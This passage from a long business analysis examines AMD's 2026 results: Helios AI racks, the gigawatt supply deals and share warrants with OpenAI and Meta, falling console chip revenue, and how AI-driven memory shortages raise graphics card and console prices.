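On these estimates, Instinct and EPYC each supplied around half of Data Center's growth over the year. Instinct's revenue grew by an estimated 231%, well above the doubling that AMD mentioned, but much of that growth comes from the weak 2025 base. Adding the $700 million of lost MI308 sales to the $750 million base cuts the growth to 71%.

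### What is in a Helios rack

AMD sold the MI350 series mainly as a component for other companies' servers. With the MI450 series, it is moving to complete racks, called Helios. Each rack combines 72 MI455X accelerators with EPYC Venice processors, Pensando networking chips and ROCm, AMD's software for programming accelerators. The design follows Open Rack Wide, Meta's specification for an extra-wide cabinet.

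A fast network inside the rack connects the accelerators so they can share one large model (scaling up), and a second network connects the rack to other racks (scaling out).

These connections are the main reason to buy a whole rack. When dozens of accelerators share a model, each has to wait for results from the others, so one slow link delays them all. A customer who buys separate servers has to design and troubleshoot the network, power supply and cooling. AMD and its partners can do this work once for all buyers. StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a summary of AMD's call for the third quarter of 2025, reports that AMD expected to sell the MI450 mostly in racks at first.

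A rack brings AMD revenue from processors and networking as well as accelerators. It also creates a new risk, because one late component can delay the whole system. AMD does not assemble the racks in its own factories. In late 2025 it sold the manufacturing business of ZT Systems, a server maker it had bought.

### The production timetable

Su said in August that Helios was in production. She expected shipments to begin late in the third quarter, increase in the fourth and again in the first quarter of 2027, and keep growing through that year.

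AMD met the first of these dates. Kovar reports that it shipped the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle switched on their first racks. Su said customers were already running their latest models on the racks, though that may include trial runs. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing its first systems.

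The fourth quarter will be harder, because AMD has to make many more racks and its partners HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro are only starting to ship theirs. AMD plans to follow Helios in 2027 with a rack that uses MI500 accelerators and a new processor called Verano, and to release a new rack every year after that. So customers will still be installing Helios when its successor launches.

### Performance and software

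AMD says Helios delivers up to 15% more throughput than the competition at the same rack power, and up to 30% more tokens per dollar. Throughput is the amount of work a system completes in a given time. AMD made both comparisons itself, and the figures are the best cases among the workloads it chose. A seller can increase tokens per dollar by lowering the price as well as by building a faster machine.

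In November, Su cited evidence from customers rather than an independent benchmark, which would run the same models on both systems under the same rules. She said one engineer at Anthropic used Claude, the company's AI model, to get its newest model running on a rack of MI355X chips in a weekend. The example is stronger evidence about software than about speed, but software has long been one of AMD's main obstacles. Developers wrote much of the world's AI code for chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, and adapting it to AMD's chips used to take skilled engineers a long time.

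In July AMD introduced ROCm.ai, a tool that lets coding agents move code to its chips. The company says more than three million models now run on those chips without changes. If agents make it easy to move code to AMD's chips, they also make it easy to move it off, so AMD would gain customers more easily but have more trouble keeping them.

### The agreements

AMD's largest customers have agreed to buy accelerators over several years, and most of the agreements state the amount in gigawatts of electrical power.

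| Customer | Size | Start | Share warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | First half of 2027 | None announced |
| Microsoft | "At scale", no figure | Not stated | None announced |

The OpenAI agreement came first, in October 2025. On a call recorded in Xueqiu's *AMD(AMD) 宣布 AMD 与 OpenAI 建立战略合作伙伴关系会议记录*, Su described it as a "definitive agreement" covering several generations of Instinct. The first gigawatt uses the MI450 series. AMD announced a deal of the same size with Meta in February 2026.

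Anthropic's agreement followed in the summer. AMD and Anthropic will also work together for several years, using Claude to improve ROCm and adapt software to Instinct. Microsoft will install Helios in its Azure cloud to run advanced models for itself and its customers.

Oracle ordered MI450 accelerators and planned to begin with 50,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Up Y/Y, Shares Fall*. That would fill about 700 Helios racks, at 72 accelerators per rack.

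### What a gigawatt is worth

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. AI companies plan in gigawatts because electricity is often harder to get than chips. The power a company secures for a site limits how much equipment it can run there.

Gigawatts also suit agreements that last for years. Nobody knows how many chips OpenAI will need for its sixth gigawatt, because AMD has not yet designed all of them. Each new generation should do more computing with the same power, so a gigawatt of chips in 2029 may provide far more computing than one in 2026 and may also cost more.

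AMD puts its revenue per gigawatt at "double-digit billions" of dollars. When Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, suggested at least $15 billion on the August call, Su replied that AMD was still in the double-digit range, without confirming or rejecting his number.

The 14 gigawatts for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic would bring AMD $140 billion over several years at $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest possible reading, or $210 billion at Arya's minimum of $15 billion. AMD's revenue for all of 2026 should be about $52 billion if it meets its fourth-quarter forecast. But Anthropic's two gigawatts are a maximum, and the later gigawatts for OpenAI and Meta depend on data centers that nobody has built yet.

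### How the share warrants work

AMD gave OpenAI and Meta warrants in return for their orders. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and each company's warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent per share, or $1.6 million for the full allotment.

The warrants vest in stages, and the holder can use each part once it vests. The first stage requires the first gigawatt, and later stages require purchases to rise toward six, so a customer that stops buying gets no more shares. AMD's share price must also reach certain levels, up to $600 for the last part of OpenAI's warrant, and the customer must meet technical and commercial targets.

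OpenAI's and Meta's full warrants were each worth about $72.6 billion in late November, according to *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026). That implies a share price of about $454, too low for the last part of OpenAI's warrant to vest.

The warrants dilute existing shareholders' ownership of AMD. Colliander (2026) calculates in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that OpenAI and Meta could together end up with about a sixth of the company. AMD had 1,632 million shares in the second quarter, and 320 million more would bring the total to 1,952 million. Existing shareholders would gain only if the agreements made AMD about 20% more valuable than it would otherwise be.

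The warrants also work like a discount, which has grown much larger as AMD's share price has risen. Just before the OpenAI announcement, AMD's shares cost about $165, so 160 million of them were worth $26 billion, or $4.4 billion for each of the six gigawatts. At the November price, they are worth about $12 billion per gigawatt, close to what AMD expects to earn from selling the equipment. AMD promised a fixed number of shares instead of a fixed amount of money, so the discount grows when better business results raise the share price.

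AMD recorded the cost of the warrants in the third quarter, as deliveries began. The charge was $1,097 million, or 66 cents per share, as International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) explains. The charge involved no cash, and AMD excludes it from its non-GAAP earnings of $2.09 per share. But the warrants helped win the orders, so investors who look only at non-GAAP earnings see the sales without part of their cost.

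### Why critics call such deals circular

Critics object that suppliers are helping to pay for their own sales. OpenAI could sell the AMD shares it receives and spend the money on more AMD accelerators. Those orders would raise AMD's revenue and perhaps its share price, which would make OpenAI's remaining shares more valuable and its next order easier to afford. If AMD's share price fell, its customers would lose some of their funding when AMD most needed their orders.

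AMD argues that the warrants give both sides the same interests. When AMD announced the OpenAI deal, Hu said that it would create value for the shareholders of both companies and add substantially to AMD's non-GAAP earnings per share. The vesting rules support part of this argument, because OpenAI has to buy the equipment before it receives the shares, and AMD's share price has to rise before the later stages vest.

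The rules give AMD weaker protection against overpaying, because OpenAI's warrant gains value when AMD's share price rises, even if the cause is strong EPYC sales or general enthusiasm for AI. The rules also don't show whether OpenAI can pay for six gigawatts out of its own income. The critics have a point if OpenAI has to keep selling AMD shares to pay AMD. If it can pay from its own income, the demand is real, although the warrant is an expensive discount.

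### The forecasts for the fourth quarter and 2027

AMD's third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion was slightly above the top of the range it had forecast in August. It expects about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, plus or minus 3%. That would be 66% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 66% Year-Over-Year Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth* (2026), and 27% more than in the third quarter. 박 reports that analysts had expected $16.2 billion.

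Most of the increase should come from Helios and EPYC. If AMD's other businesses bring in $4.8 billion, as they did in the third quarter, Data Center revenue would reach about $12.2 billion. AMD expects its AI business to overtake server processors in the quarter, so AI revenue would have to exceed $6 billion. That is two to three times the estimate for Instinct in the second quarter, although AMD may also count other parts of the Helios rack as AI revenue.

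AMD expects total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, which would take it from about $52 billion to roughly $94 billion. Data Center should supply more than 80% of that total, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026), which would be at least $75 billion.

If server processors bring in $18 billion in 2026, near the middle of what the estimates above allow, and that revenue doubles in 2027 as AMD forecasts, about $39 billion of forecast revenue is left for AI that year. An analyst on the November call put AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at roughly three gigawatts, which implies about $13 billion per gigawatt. That is between the $10 billion and $15 billion used earlier, so AMD's forecast is consistent with its agreements. To meet the forecast, AMD needs most of those three gigawatts to be deployed on time.

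### The scale of Nvidia

AMD is still much smaller than Nvidia. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports that Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers. That is nearly $108 billion, more than 12 times AMD's Data Center revenue of $8.5 billion in its own third quarter.

The gap in accelerators is wider, because at least half of AMD's figure came from server processors. Nvidia's data center business, which also includes networking and some processors, was at least 25 times the size of AMD's AI business. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was about $59 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase larger than the revenue AMD expects for all of 2026.

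AMD does not seem to have been catching up with Nvidia in the third quarter either. Its server revenue more than doubled while the whole segment grew 97%, so the rest of the segment, which is mostly Instinct, must have grown by less than 97%, compared with Nvidia's 103%. Helios shipments had barely begun, so the fourth quarter will be a better test of whether AMD can narrow the gap.

AMD could grow quickly without overtaking Nvidia. It forecasts that the accelerator market will grow more than 45% a year, to about $1.4 trillion by 2030. If that is right, each percentage point of the market would be worth about $14 billion a year, slightly more than AMD's total revenue in the third quarter. Nvidia would still have far more money than AMD to spend on new chips and reserving scarce components.

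### A few customers and a scarce component

Three AI companies account for all 14 gigawatts, so AMD's growth depends heavily on their plans. If one of the three gigawatts expected in 2027 were delayed until 2028, AMD would lose $10 billion to $15 billion of 2027 revenue, or 11% to 16% of its forecast total for that year. AMD lists the loss of a significant customer among the risks in its August press release.

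A delay could come from AMD's customers, which need land, buildings, electricity and money before they can use the racks. Su said in November 2025 that AMD was planning several quarters ahead with OpenAI to make sure power and supplies were available, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. A year later, an analyst asked whether customers would have the financing and land for the 2027 deployments. In the answer Kovar quotes, Su said AMD knew which data centers its accelerators were going to and had good visibility of land and power. She did not address financing, which is the harder question for customers such as OpenAI that depend on outside investors.

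Sales to Microsoft and Oracle make AMD somewhat less dependent on AI developers, although cloud companies often rent their accelerators to those same developers. Demand from scientific computing depends less on AI developers but is much smaller. LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer due in the second half of 2027, will use AMD's MI430X accelerators.

HBM could also limit sales. On the August call, Arya said Helios had almost 50% more HBM than the competition and asked whether this exposed AMD to rising memory prices. Su replied that the extra memory helps with large models, which need fewer accelerators when each can hold more of the weights. Medium-sized models benefit less, and AMD could offer versions with less memory for those models.

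Su also said AMD had "very good visibility" of the HBM it would receive for 2027. That makes a shortage less likely, but she did not say whether AMD had fixed the price. In November, AMD still named HBM among the components limiting its growth. Nvidia needs far more of the same kind of memory, so AMD is competing for supply with a customer that memory makers have strong reasons not to disappoint.

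## Console chips and the fall in gaming revenue

AMD's console revenue depends on when Sony and Microsoft buy chips, which is usually months before shops sell the finished consoles.

### How the semi-custom business works

A console maker first decides what its next machine should do, how much power it can use and roughly what it should cost. It then commissions AMD to design a single chip that holds the CPU and the graphics processor. Design begins years before the console goes on sale, and the console maker pays engineering fees toward it.

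Once production starts, AMD earns its money by selling the chips. Developers write a console's games for its chip, so Sony cannot easily switch to another supplier partway through the life of the PlayStation 5 (PS5). AMD has no competitor for those orders, but it cannot sell Sony's chip to anyone else, so its sales are limited by how many consoles Sony wants to build.

TechSpot also counts the chips in the Asus ROG Xbox Ally X and Lenovo Legion Go 2 handhelds as semi-custom. Both use Ryzen Z2 processors, which AMD sells to several manufacturers, so these chips aren't semi-custom in the usual sense.

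AMD often records revenue from semi-custom chips earlier than revenue from other chips. If the customer can't cancel its order and nobody else can use the chips, AMD records the revenue while they are being made. The chip in a console sold in December may have added to AMD's revenue that summer.

Changes in console makers' stock can make AMD's chip shipments swing more than console sales do. Suppose a company sells 5 million consoles a quarter and buys 5 million chips. Sales then fall 10% to 4.5 million, and the company decides it has a million too many consoles in stock. It sells those first and orders only 3.5 million chips, 30% fewer than before. The next quarter it orders 4.5 million chips, so AMD's shipments rise 29% although console sales have not changed.

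### From launch shortage to surplus

Sony released the PS5 and Microsoft the Xbox Series X and S in November 2020. At the time, AMD reported its console chips with its server processors in a segment called Enterprise, Embedded and Semi-Custom, and reported Radeon in a different segment. In 2022 it created a Gaming segment for console chips and Radeon and recalculated the 2021 figures to match. It merged that segment with Client in 2025.

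The annual figures below are in millions of dollars and include Radeon.

| Year | Gaming revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,607 | |
| 2022 | 6,805 | +21% |
| 2023 | 6,212 | −9% |
| 2024 | 2,595 | −58% |
| 2025 | about 3,900 | +51% |

For the first two years, Sony and Microsoft could not make enough consoles to meet demand, partly because of a worldwide chip shortage. AMD's gaming revenue peaked in 2022, when supply improved. PS5 sales peaked later, at 20.8 million in the year to March 2024, and fell 11% to 18.5 million the following year.

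Those sales figures show no drop comparable to the 58% fall in AMD's gaming revenue in 2024. AMD said at the time that Sony and Microsoft were reducing their stocks of chips. They had bought chips faster than they sold consoles and were now buying them more slowly than they sold consoles, as in the example above. Weaker Radeon sales also contributed.

The recovery in 2025 was also a misleading guide to demand from players. AMD attributed the 51% rise in gaming revenue that year to higher semi-custom sales and strong demand for Radeon. Third-quarter gaming revenue was up 181%, compared with the worst quarter of the slump. Yet Microsoft's revenue from Xbox hardware was still falling, and PS5 sales from April to June 2025 were only slightly higher than a year earlier.

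### Console sales in the second quarter of 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, semi-custom revenue fell from an already low level a year earlier, but AMD reported that higher Radeon sales more than offset the decline.

Gaming revenue rose by $59 million from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Semi-custom revenue must have risen by more than that, because Radeon shipments fell. AMD's console business had its usual spring increase, but it was much smaller than in the unusually strong spring of 2025, when gaming revenue grew by $475 million between the same two quarters.

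Console sales fell too. Sony sold 1.6 million PS5s from April to June 2026, 36% fewer than a year earlier, according to the Chinese gaming site 3DM (*营收115亿创纪录但AMD游戏业务却惨跌31% 主因是XBOX和PS主机卖不动*, 2026). Microsoft does not publish Xbox unit sales, but its hardware revenue fell 29%, which it attributed to selling fewer consoles.

Xbox console revenue fell 29%, but unit sales probably fell by more because Microsoft had raised prices during the year. If it earned 5% more per console on average, it sold about 32% fewer consoles.

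These declines are close to the 31% fall in AMD's gaming revenue, and 3DM presents them as the explanation for it. The match is partly luck, because many of the chips AMD sold in the spring were for consoles that would reach shops later in the year, and AMD's figure also includes Radeon. In the second quarter of 2025, AMD's semi-custom revenue rose strongly while Xbox hardware revenue fell 22%. Still, weak retail sales are a good reason for Sony and Microsoft to order fewer chips, particularly after the surplus of 2023 and 2024.

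### Why consoles became more expensive

Consoles normally get cheaper with age. The PlayStation 4 cost $400 in the United States in 2013 and $300 three years later. Manufacturing costs fall as chips shrink and production becomes more efficient, so console makers can cut prices to reach people who would not pay the launch price.

Sony and Microsoft have done the opposite with the current generation. These are the main increases for the standard PS5 with a disc drive and the Xbox Series X in the United States:

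| Date | Console | Old price | New price | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Xbox Series X | $500 | $600 | Market conditions and rising development costs |
| August 2025 | PS5 | $500 | $550 | A difficult economic environment |
| October 2025 | Xbox Series X | $600 | $650 | Changes in the wider economy |
| April 2026 | PS5 | $550 | $650 | Continued pressures in the global economy |

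Both consoles now cost 30% more than they did at launch. Sony also raised prices in Europe in April 2025, citing inflation and exchange rates.

The reasons the companies gave are too vague to show how much of each price increase came from components. The 2025 increases followed new US tariffs on imports, and most of these increases came before the sharpest rise in memory prices. Memory prices are a more likely cause of the 2026 increase, because by then data centers were buying so much memory that other buyers had to pay more. TechSpot blames AI data centers for raising the prices of both consoles and PCs.

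### Can age and price be separated?

AMD expected a weak year for console chips before it began warning about gaming demand and component costs. In February 2026, Su forecast that semi-custom revenue would fall by a significant double-digit percentage over the year because the consoles were entering their seventh year. On the May call, AMD said the first-quarter decline was "as expected at this stage of the console cycle".

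AMD's Radeon graphics cards need the same kind of memory as the PS5 and Xbox, but in the first quarter Radeon sales rose while semi-custom sales fell. If expensive memory had been the main problem that early, it should have hurt both. But Radeon had newer products, and card makers may still have been using memory they had bought at lower prices.

PS4 sales fell 24% in the year to March 2020, when the console was about as old as the PS5 is now. If PS5 sales had fallen by 24% in the second quarter of 2026, Sony would have sold about 1.9 million consoles instead of 1.6 million. By this rough comparison, age explains two thirds of the drop of 900,000, and higher prices and other factors explain the rest.

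The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some people were putting off buying a PS4 because Sony had already announced that the PS5 would arrive in late 2020, so age alone may have reduced PS4 sales by less than 24%. On the other hand, Sony announced the April 2026 price increase a few days in advance, and anyone who hurried to buy a PS5 in March moved a sale out of the second quarter, which made the drop look larger.

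The two causes would be hard to separate even with better data. By its sixth year, a console has already reached the people who want it most, and those who are left tend to care more about price. A $100 increase therefore hurts sales more late in the cycle than it would have in 2021, when buyers were paying resellers well over the official price. Expensive components also prevent the price cuts that usually keep an old console selling.

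AMD is also not in the best position to judge the cause. It sees how many chips Sony orders, but Sony may order fewer because players have lost interest, because the console is too expensive, or because it cannot get enough memory at a price it will accept. Su attributed the second-quarter fall to the stage of the console cycle, which is consistent with AMD's forecasts since February but does not rule out that prices also contributed.

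On the third-quarter results call in November, Su put more emphasis on prices. She said higher component costs had raised the price of whole systems and led to "a bit of a slowdown in the sell-through", as quoted by TechSpot. She was speaking about consumer markets in general, so the remark includes consoles but doesn't show how much they were affected.

### AMD's forecasts for the second half

In May, Hu told analysts that gaming revenue in the second half of 2026 would be more than 20% lower than in the first. AMD blamed higher memory and component costs, and its warning covered all gaming revenue, not only graphics cards.

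First-half gaming revenue was $1,499 million, so a fall of more than 20% would put the second half below about $1,199 million. That would not be unusual, since gaming revenue also fell from the first half to the second in 2022 (by 7%), 2023 (14%) and 2024 (35%). It rose in 2025, when console makers were still restocking.

Hu gave a more specific forecast in August, predicting a "strong double-digit decline" in gaming revenue from the second quarter to the third, according to StatementDog's transcript. Roach (2026) accordingly wrote in *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year*, published by Tom's Hardware, that gaming would continue to decline.

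Third-quarter gaming revenue was $773 million, less than 1% below the second quarter, although AMD had forecast a "strong" double-digit decline. A 10% decline would have meant $701 million, so AMD beat its forecast by at least $72 million. If "strong" meant 20%, AMD beat it by $150 million. Total revenue was $377 million above the middle of AMD's forecast range, and gaming may have accounted for between a fifth and two fifths of that difference.

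One possible explanation is that Sony or Microsoft took chips in the third quarter that AMD had expected to deliver in the fourth, perhaps to finish more consoles before memory became even more expensive. Gaming revenue would then drop sharply at the end of the year. Another is that demand for consoles or graphics cards was better than AMD had feared, in which case it should hold up longer. Su's comment about slower sell-through fits the first explanation better, since it suggests that AMD's customers were not selling unusually well.

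Fourth-quarter results will show whether the May forecast was right. The table applies several possible declines to the third quarter's $773 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change from Q3 to Q4 | Q4 gaming revenue | Second half | Compared with first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 773 | 1,546 | +3% |
| −20% | 618 | 1,391 | −7% |
| −35% | 502 | 1,275 | −15% |
| −45% | 425 | 1,198 | −20% |

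Gaming revenue fell about 35% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Even if it fell that much between the same quarters of 2026, second-half revenue would be only 15% below first-half revenue. For the May forecast to be right, fourth-quarter revenue would have to be no more than about $426 million, which is half the year-earlier figure and less than the $462 million of 2024's worst quarter. The forecast was probably too pessimistic, unless Sony and Microsoft took many of their chips early.

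AMD forecasts total revenue of $17 billion for the fourth quarter, plus or minus $510 million. That range is wide enough that the forecast doesn't rule out a $347 million fall in gaming revenue, to $426 million.

Gaming revenue in 2026 would be about $2.7 billion if the May forecast is right, or $3.0 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third. Those totals would be 31% and 22% lower than in 2025, but still higher than in 2024. The 2024 slump was deeper and had little to do with component prices.

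### The next consoles

A new generation would restart the cycle, and AMD is working on at least one new console. In June 2025, Microsoft announced a multiyear agreement to develop chips with AMD for its next Xbox. Su said in February 2026 that the chip was on course to support a launch in 2027. In March, Microsoft code-named the console Project Helix and said developers would start receiving early versions in 2027, which leaves little time for a launch the same year.

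Sony has been less definite. In October 2025, Mark Cerny, the lead architect of the PS5, presented new graphics technology with AMD and spoke of using it in a console in a few years.

AMD shipped the first chips for the 2020 consoles in the second quarter of that year, about half a year before the consoles went on sale. In the third quarter, revenue in the segment that included those chips doubled from the quarter before, partly because of server processors. If the next Xbox arrives in November 2027, a similar schedule would bring AMD its first substantial revenue from it in the middle of that year. If the launch slips to 2028, AMD faces another full year of selling chips for the current consoles.

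Microsoft and Sony will also have to decide what to charge. A more powerful console will probably need more memory, and TechSpot reports that the memory maker SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030. Microsoft and Sony could charge more, accept larger losses on each console or delay the launch. A high price or a delay would reduce AMD's sales in the early years.

AMD is also selling custom designs to other industries. In May, it said that data center and communications customers were commissioning more semi-custom chips, which it counts under Embedded, and that it was designing a special version of the MI450 accelerator with Meta. That revenue does not appear under Gaming, even where the business model is the same.

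Consoles are unlikely to regain their old importance to AMD. Gaming revenue reached a record $6.8 billion in 2022, which was 29% of the company's total. The same amount would be about 7% of the $94 billion in total revenue that AMD forecasts for 2027.

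## Memory prices, graphics cards and PCs

Graphics cards, consoles and PCs use memory from the same factories that supply AI data centers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. When they devote more of their output to AI servers, less memory is left for other customers and its price rises.

### How AI servers cause a memory shortage

An AI server needs ordinary DRAM modules to hold the data its CPUs are working on, besides the HBM on its accelerators. AI agents add to the demand for ordinary DRAM because every sandbox they use needs some of its own.

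Graphics cards, the PS5 and the current Xbox consoles use GDDR, which moves data faster than ordinary DRAM and costs less than HBM. Manufacturers make all three types of memory from silicon wafers on similar equipment and can gradually move capacity from one to another.

HBM takes up a lot of that capacity. In 2024, Micron told investors that HBM3E, then its newest HBM, took about three times as many wafers to make as the same number of gigabytes of DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers. HBM chips are larger because vertical connections run through them, and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack of chips.

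If manufacturers use 100 wafers a day for ordinary DRAM and switch 10 of them to HBM, the supply of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%. The 10 HBM wafers hold only as much data as 3.3 wafers of ordinary DRAM, so total memory output falls by almost 7%, even though the factories process as many wafers as before.

HBM is only part of the problem. In *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (October 2025), TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that tracks memory prices, predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in 2026 because cloud companies were ordering so much of it for their servers. If that was right, manufacturers had a good reason to sell data centers DDR5 as well as HBM, and little reason to make more memory for gamers. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers.

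The pattern continued in the second quarter of 2026. Manufacturers added some capacity but used most of it for servers, and their stocks of unsold memory fell to historic lows, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Samsung's DRAM revenue rose 63% from the previous quarter to $61 billion, more than five times AMD's total revenue.

### How far prices rose

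Large buyers such as PC makers and cloud companies mostly pay contract prices, which they negotiate with memory manufacturers, usually every quarter. The table shows TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM. The index starts at 100 in the third quarter of 2025 and is calculated from the midpoint of each range.

| Quarter | Change from the previous quarter | Index |
|---|---|---|
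| Q3 2025 | | 100 |
| Q4 2025 | +18% to +23% (forecast) | 121 |
| Q1 2026 | +90% to +95% | 232 |
| Q2 2026 | +58% to +63% (forecast) | 372 |
| Q3 2026 | +13% to +18% (forecast) | 430 |

Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* (2026) reports that the first-quarter increase was a record and gives the forecast for the second quarter. That forecast was probably about right, because TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* (2026) found that manufacturers shipped only modestly more memory in the second quarter, so most of the 59.5% rise in revenue must have come from higher prices.

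The index is an average across many products, and GDDR prices may have risen by more or less. DQ India's *Transition between DRAM generations drives diverging 3Q25 price trends* (2025) reported that GDDR6, the type on AMD's current gaming cards, was already in short supply in the third quarter of 2025. I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) relayed TrendForce's forecast that GDDR prices would rise further in the second quarter of 2026, despite weakening demand for gaming devices, because manufacturers were giving GDDR so little capacity.

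Memory prices rose more slowly in the third quarter, partly because buyers could not afford more. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) described PC and smartphone makers as reaching their limit. Prices were still rising from a very high level, so the slowdown did not make graphics cards cheaper to build.

### When supply might improve

All three big manufacturers are adding capacity and opening new factories, according to the July 22 issue of TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). But cloud companies may buy much of the new output. TrendForce (2026) reported in July that the industry already expected a shortage of server DRAM in 2027 and that cloud companies were buying in advance.

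TrendForce found that a shortage of server CPUs had slowed server assembly in the second quarter, so US cloud companies were building up stocks of DRAM. This means that part of the memory missing from consumer products has been sitting in warehouses. The companies could draw on those stocks for a while once more CPUs arrive, but so far they have preferred to keep buying.

Most forecasts point to a long memory shortage. Intel does not expect it to improve in 2027, according to TechSpot, and SK Hynix's estimate is 2030. SK Hynix benefits from that view, because customers who expect years of shortage are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. For phone memory, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) predicted smaller price increases in the fourth quarter but no return to lower prices, since manufacturers were still moving capacity toward servers and HBM.

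### The cost of memory on a 16-gigabyte card

AMD and its board partners do not publish what they pay for GDDR6. The example below uses an assumed price of $50 for 16 gigabytes in the third quarter of 2025, or about $3 per gigabyte. It applies three possible price increases to two 16-gigabyte Radeon cards, shown here with their US launch prices: the RX 9060 XT ($349) and the RX 9070 XT ($599).

| GDDR6 price | Memory cost | Increase | $349 card | $599 card |
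|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | $100 | $50 | $399 (+14%) | $649 (+8%) |
| Triples | $150 | $100 | $449 (+29%) | $699 (+17%) |
| Rises as much as the index | $215 | $165 | $514 (+47%) | $764 (+28%) |

Both cards need the same amount of memory, so the percentage increase is much larger for the cheaper one. Its buyers are also likely to have less money to spare. AMD sells an 8-gigabyte version of the RX 9060 XT, which halves the extra cost but runs some newer games less well.

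The table assumes that everyone passes on the increase without adding a margin. If the board partner and the shop each add 10% to their costs, a $100 increase becomes $121 for the buyer. They could also absorb part of the increase to keep sales going.

Shop prices in France suggest that someone absorbed part of it. On November 4, the price tracker published with Le Comptoir du Hardware's *AMD signe un trimestre record, mais s'attend à une année 2027 difficile* (2026) showed RX 9070 XT cards from €594 to €971. The cheapest cost about €495 before France's 20% sales tax. That is less than the American launch price, which also excludes tax, unless a euro was worth more than $1.21. RX 9060 XT prices started at €309, probably for the 8-gigabyte version, and were falling.

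These prices don't fit the larger increases in the table. Retailers may have been selling cards with memory that the board partners bought earlier, or cutting their margins because demand was weak. Prices from one day in one country also cannot show what Americans paid in the spring. The RX 9070 XT was 20 months old by November, and cards normally get cheaper as they age, so memory costs may have kept its price from falling without pushing it far above the launch price.

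### Did AMD raise its own prices?

Board partners can buy memory themselves or get it from AMD in a bundle with the graphics processor. If AMD pays more for memory, it can raise the price of the bundle.

In October 2026, the gaming site 3DM reported in a headline that AMD "may" raise the price of these bundles again in November. The headline appears among the related stories on 3DM's *AMD第三季度营收创134亿美元纪录！游戏业务同比下滑40%* (2026). The report is unconfirmed but plausible, because GDDR6 had been getting more expensive for over a year. A November increase would be too late to affect AMD's sales in the second or third quarter, but the word "again" implies at least one earlier increase, which could have affected them.

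Bundles also make AMD's revenue a poor guide to how many cards gamers are buying. Suppose AMD sells a $200 processor bundled with $50 of memory, and the price of the memory triples to $150. If AMD passes on the increase, the bundle costs $350 instead of $250. AMD could sell 29% fewer bundles and report the same revenue, but it would earn less because the extra money goes to the memory manufacturer. Radeon unit sales may therefore have fallen by more than Radeon revenue.

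### Demand for Radeon cards

The timing fits Su's explanation that higher card prices reduced demand. Radeon sales grew year over year in the first quarter and fell only in the second, after the record rise in memory prices.

A delay of a few months is unsurprising, because board partners use up the memory they already have before paying the new price, and cards then take weeks to reach shops. Some gamers may also have bought in the first quarter after reading that prices were about to rise, which would have left fewer buyers for the second. The FPS Review's *AMD Posts Record $10.3B Q1 Revenue But Warns Gaming Will Drop* described the result as consumers leaving the upgrade cycle. Gamers can easily put off upgrading because their old cards still work.

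A shortage of GDDR can also reduce sales directly. If a board partner can get memory for only 80,000 cards, it cannot sell 100,000, whatever gamers are willing to pay. TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2* (2026) predicted higher card prices and scarcity because manufacturers had allocated limited capacity to GDDR6 and GDDR7. Su mentioned only demand. By November, Radeon cards were not obviously scarce in France, where the same price tracker showed 61 listings of the RX 9070 XT in stock.

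Jon Peddie Research counted 11.6 million desktop graphics cards shipped in the second quarter of 2025 and estimated that about 6% of them, or roughly 700,000, were AMD's Radeon cards. Nearly all the rest were Nvidia's. If AMD earned an average of $350 from each card, its Radeon revenue was about $250 million, less than a quarter of its gaming revenue that quarter. The average is a guess, but on these figures even a steep fall in Radeon sales could not explain most of the $343 million decline in gaming revenue.

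### Why PC processor revenue still rose 23%

PC makers faced the same memory prices, yet AMD's Client revenue grew 23% in the second quarter to a little over $3 billion. The growth came from notebook chips. In its quarterly filing, AMD (2026) attributes a 34% rise in processor shipments mainly to Ryzen chips for mobile PCs, and revenue from these chips reached a record.

Desktop sales fell, which AMD gives as one reason the average selling price of its PC processors declined 6%. The average fell only 3% over the first half of the year, so it must have been roughly flat in the first quarter, and the shift away from desktops must have become stronger in the second.

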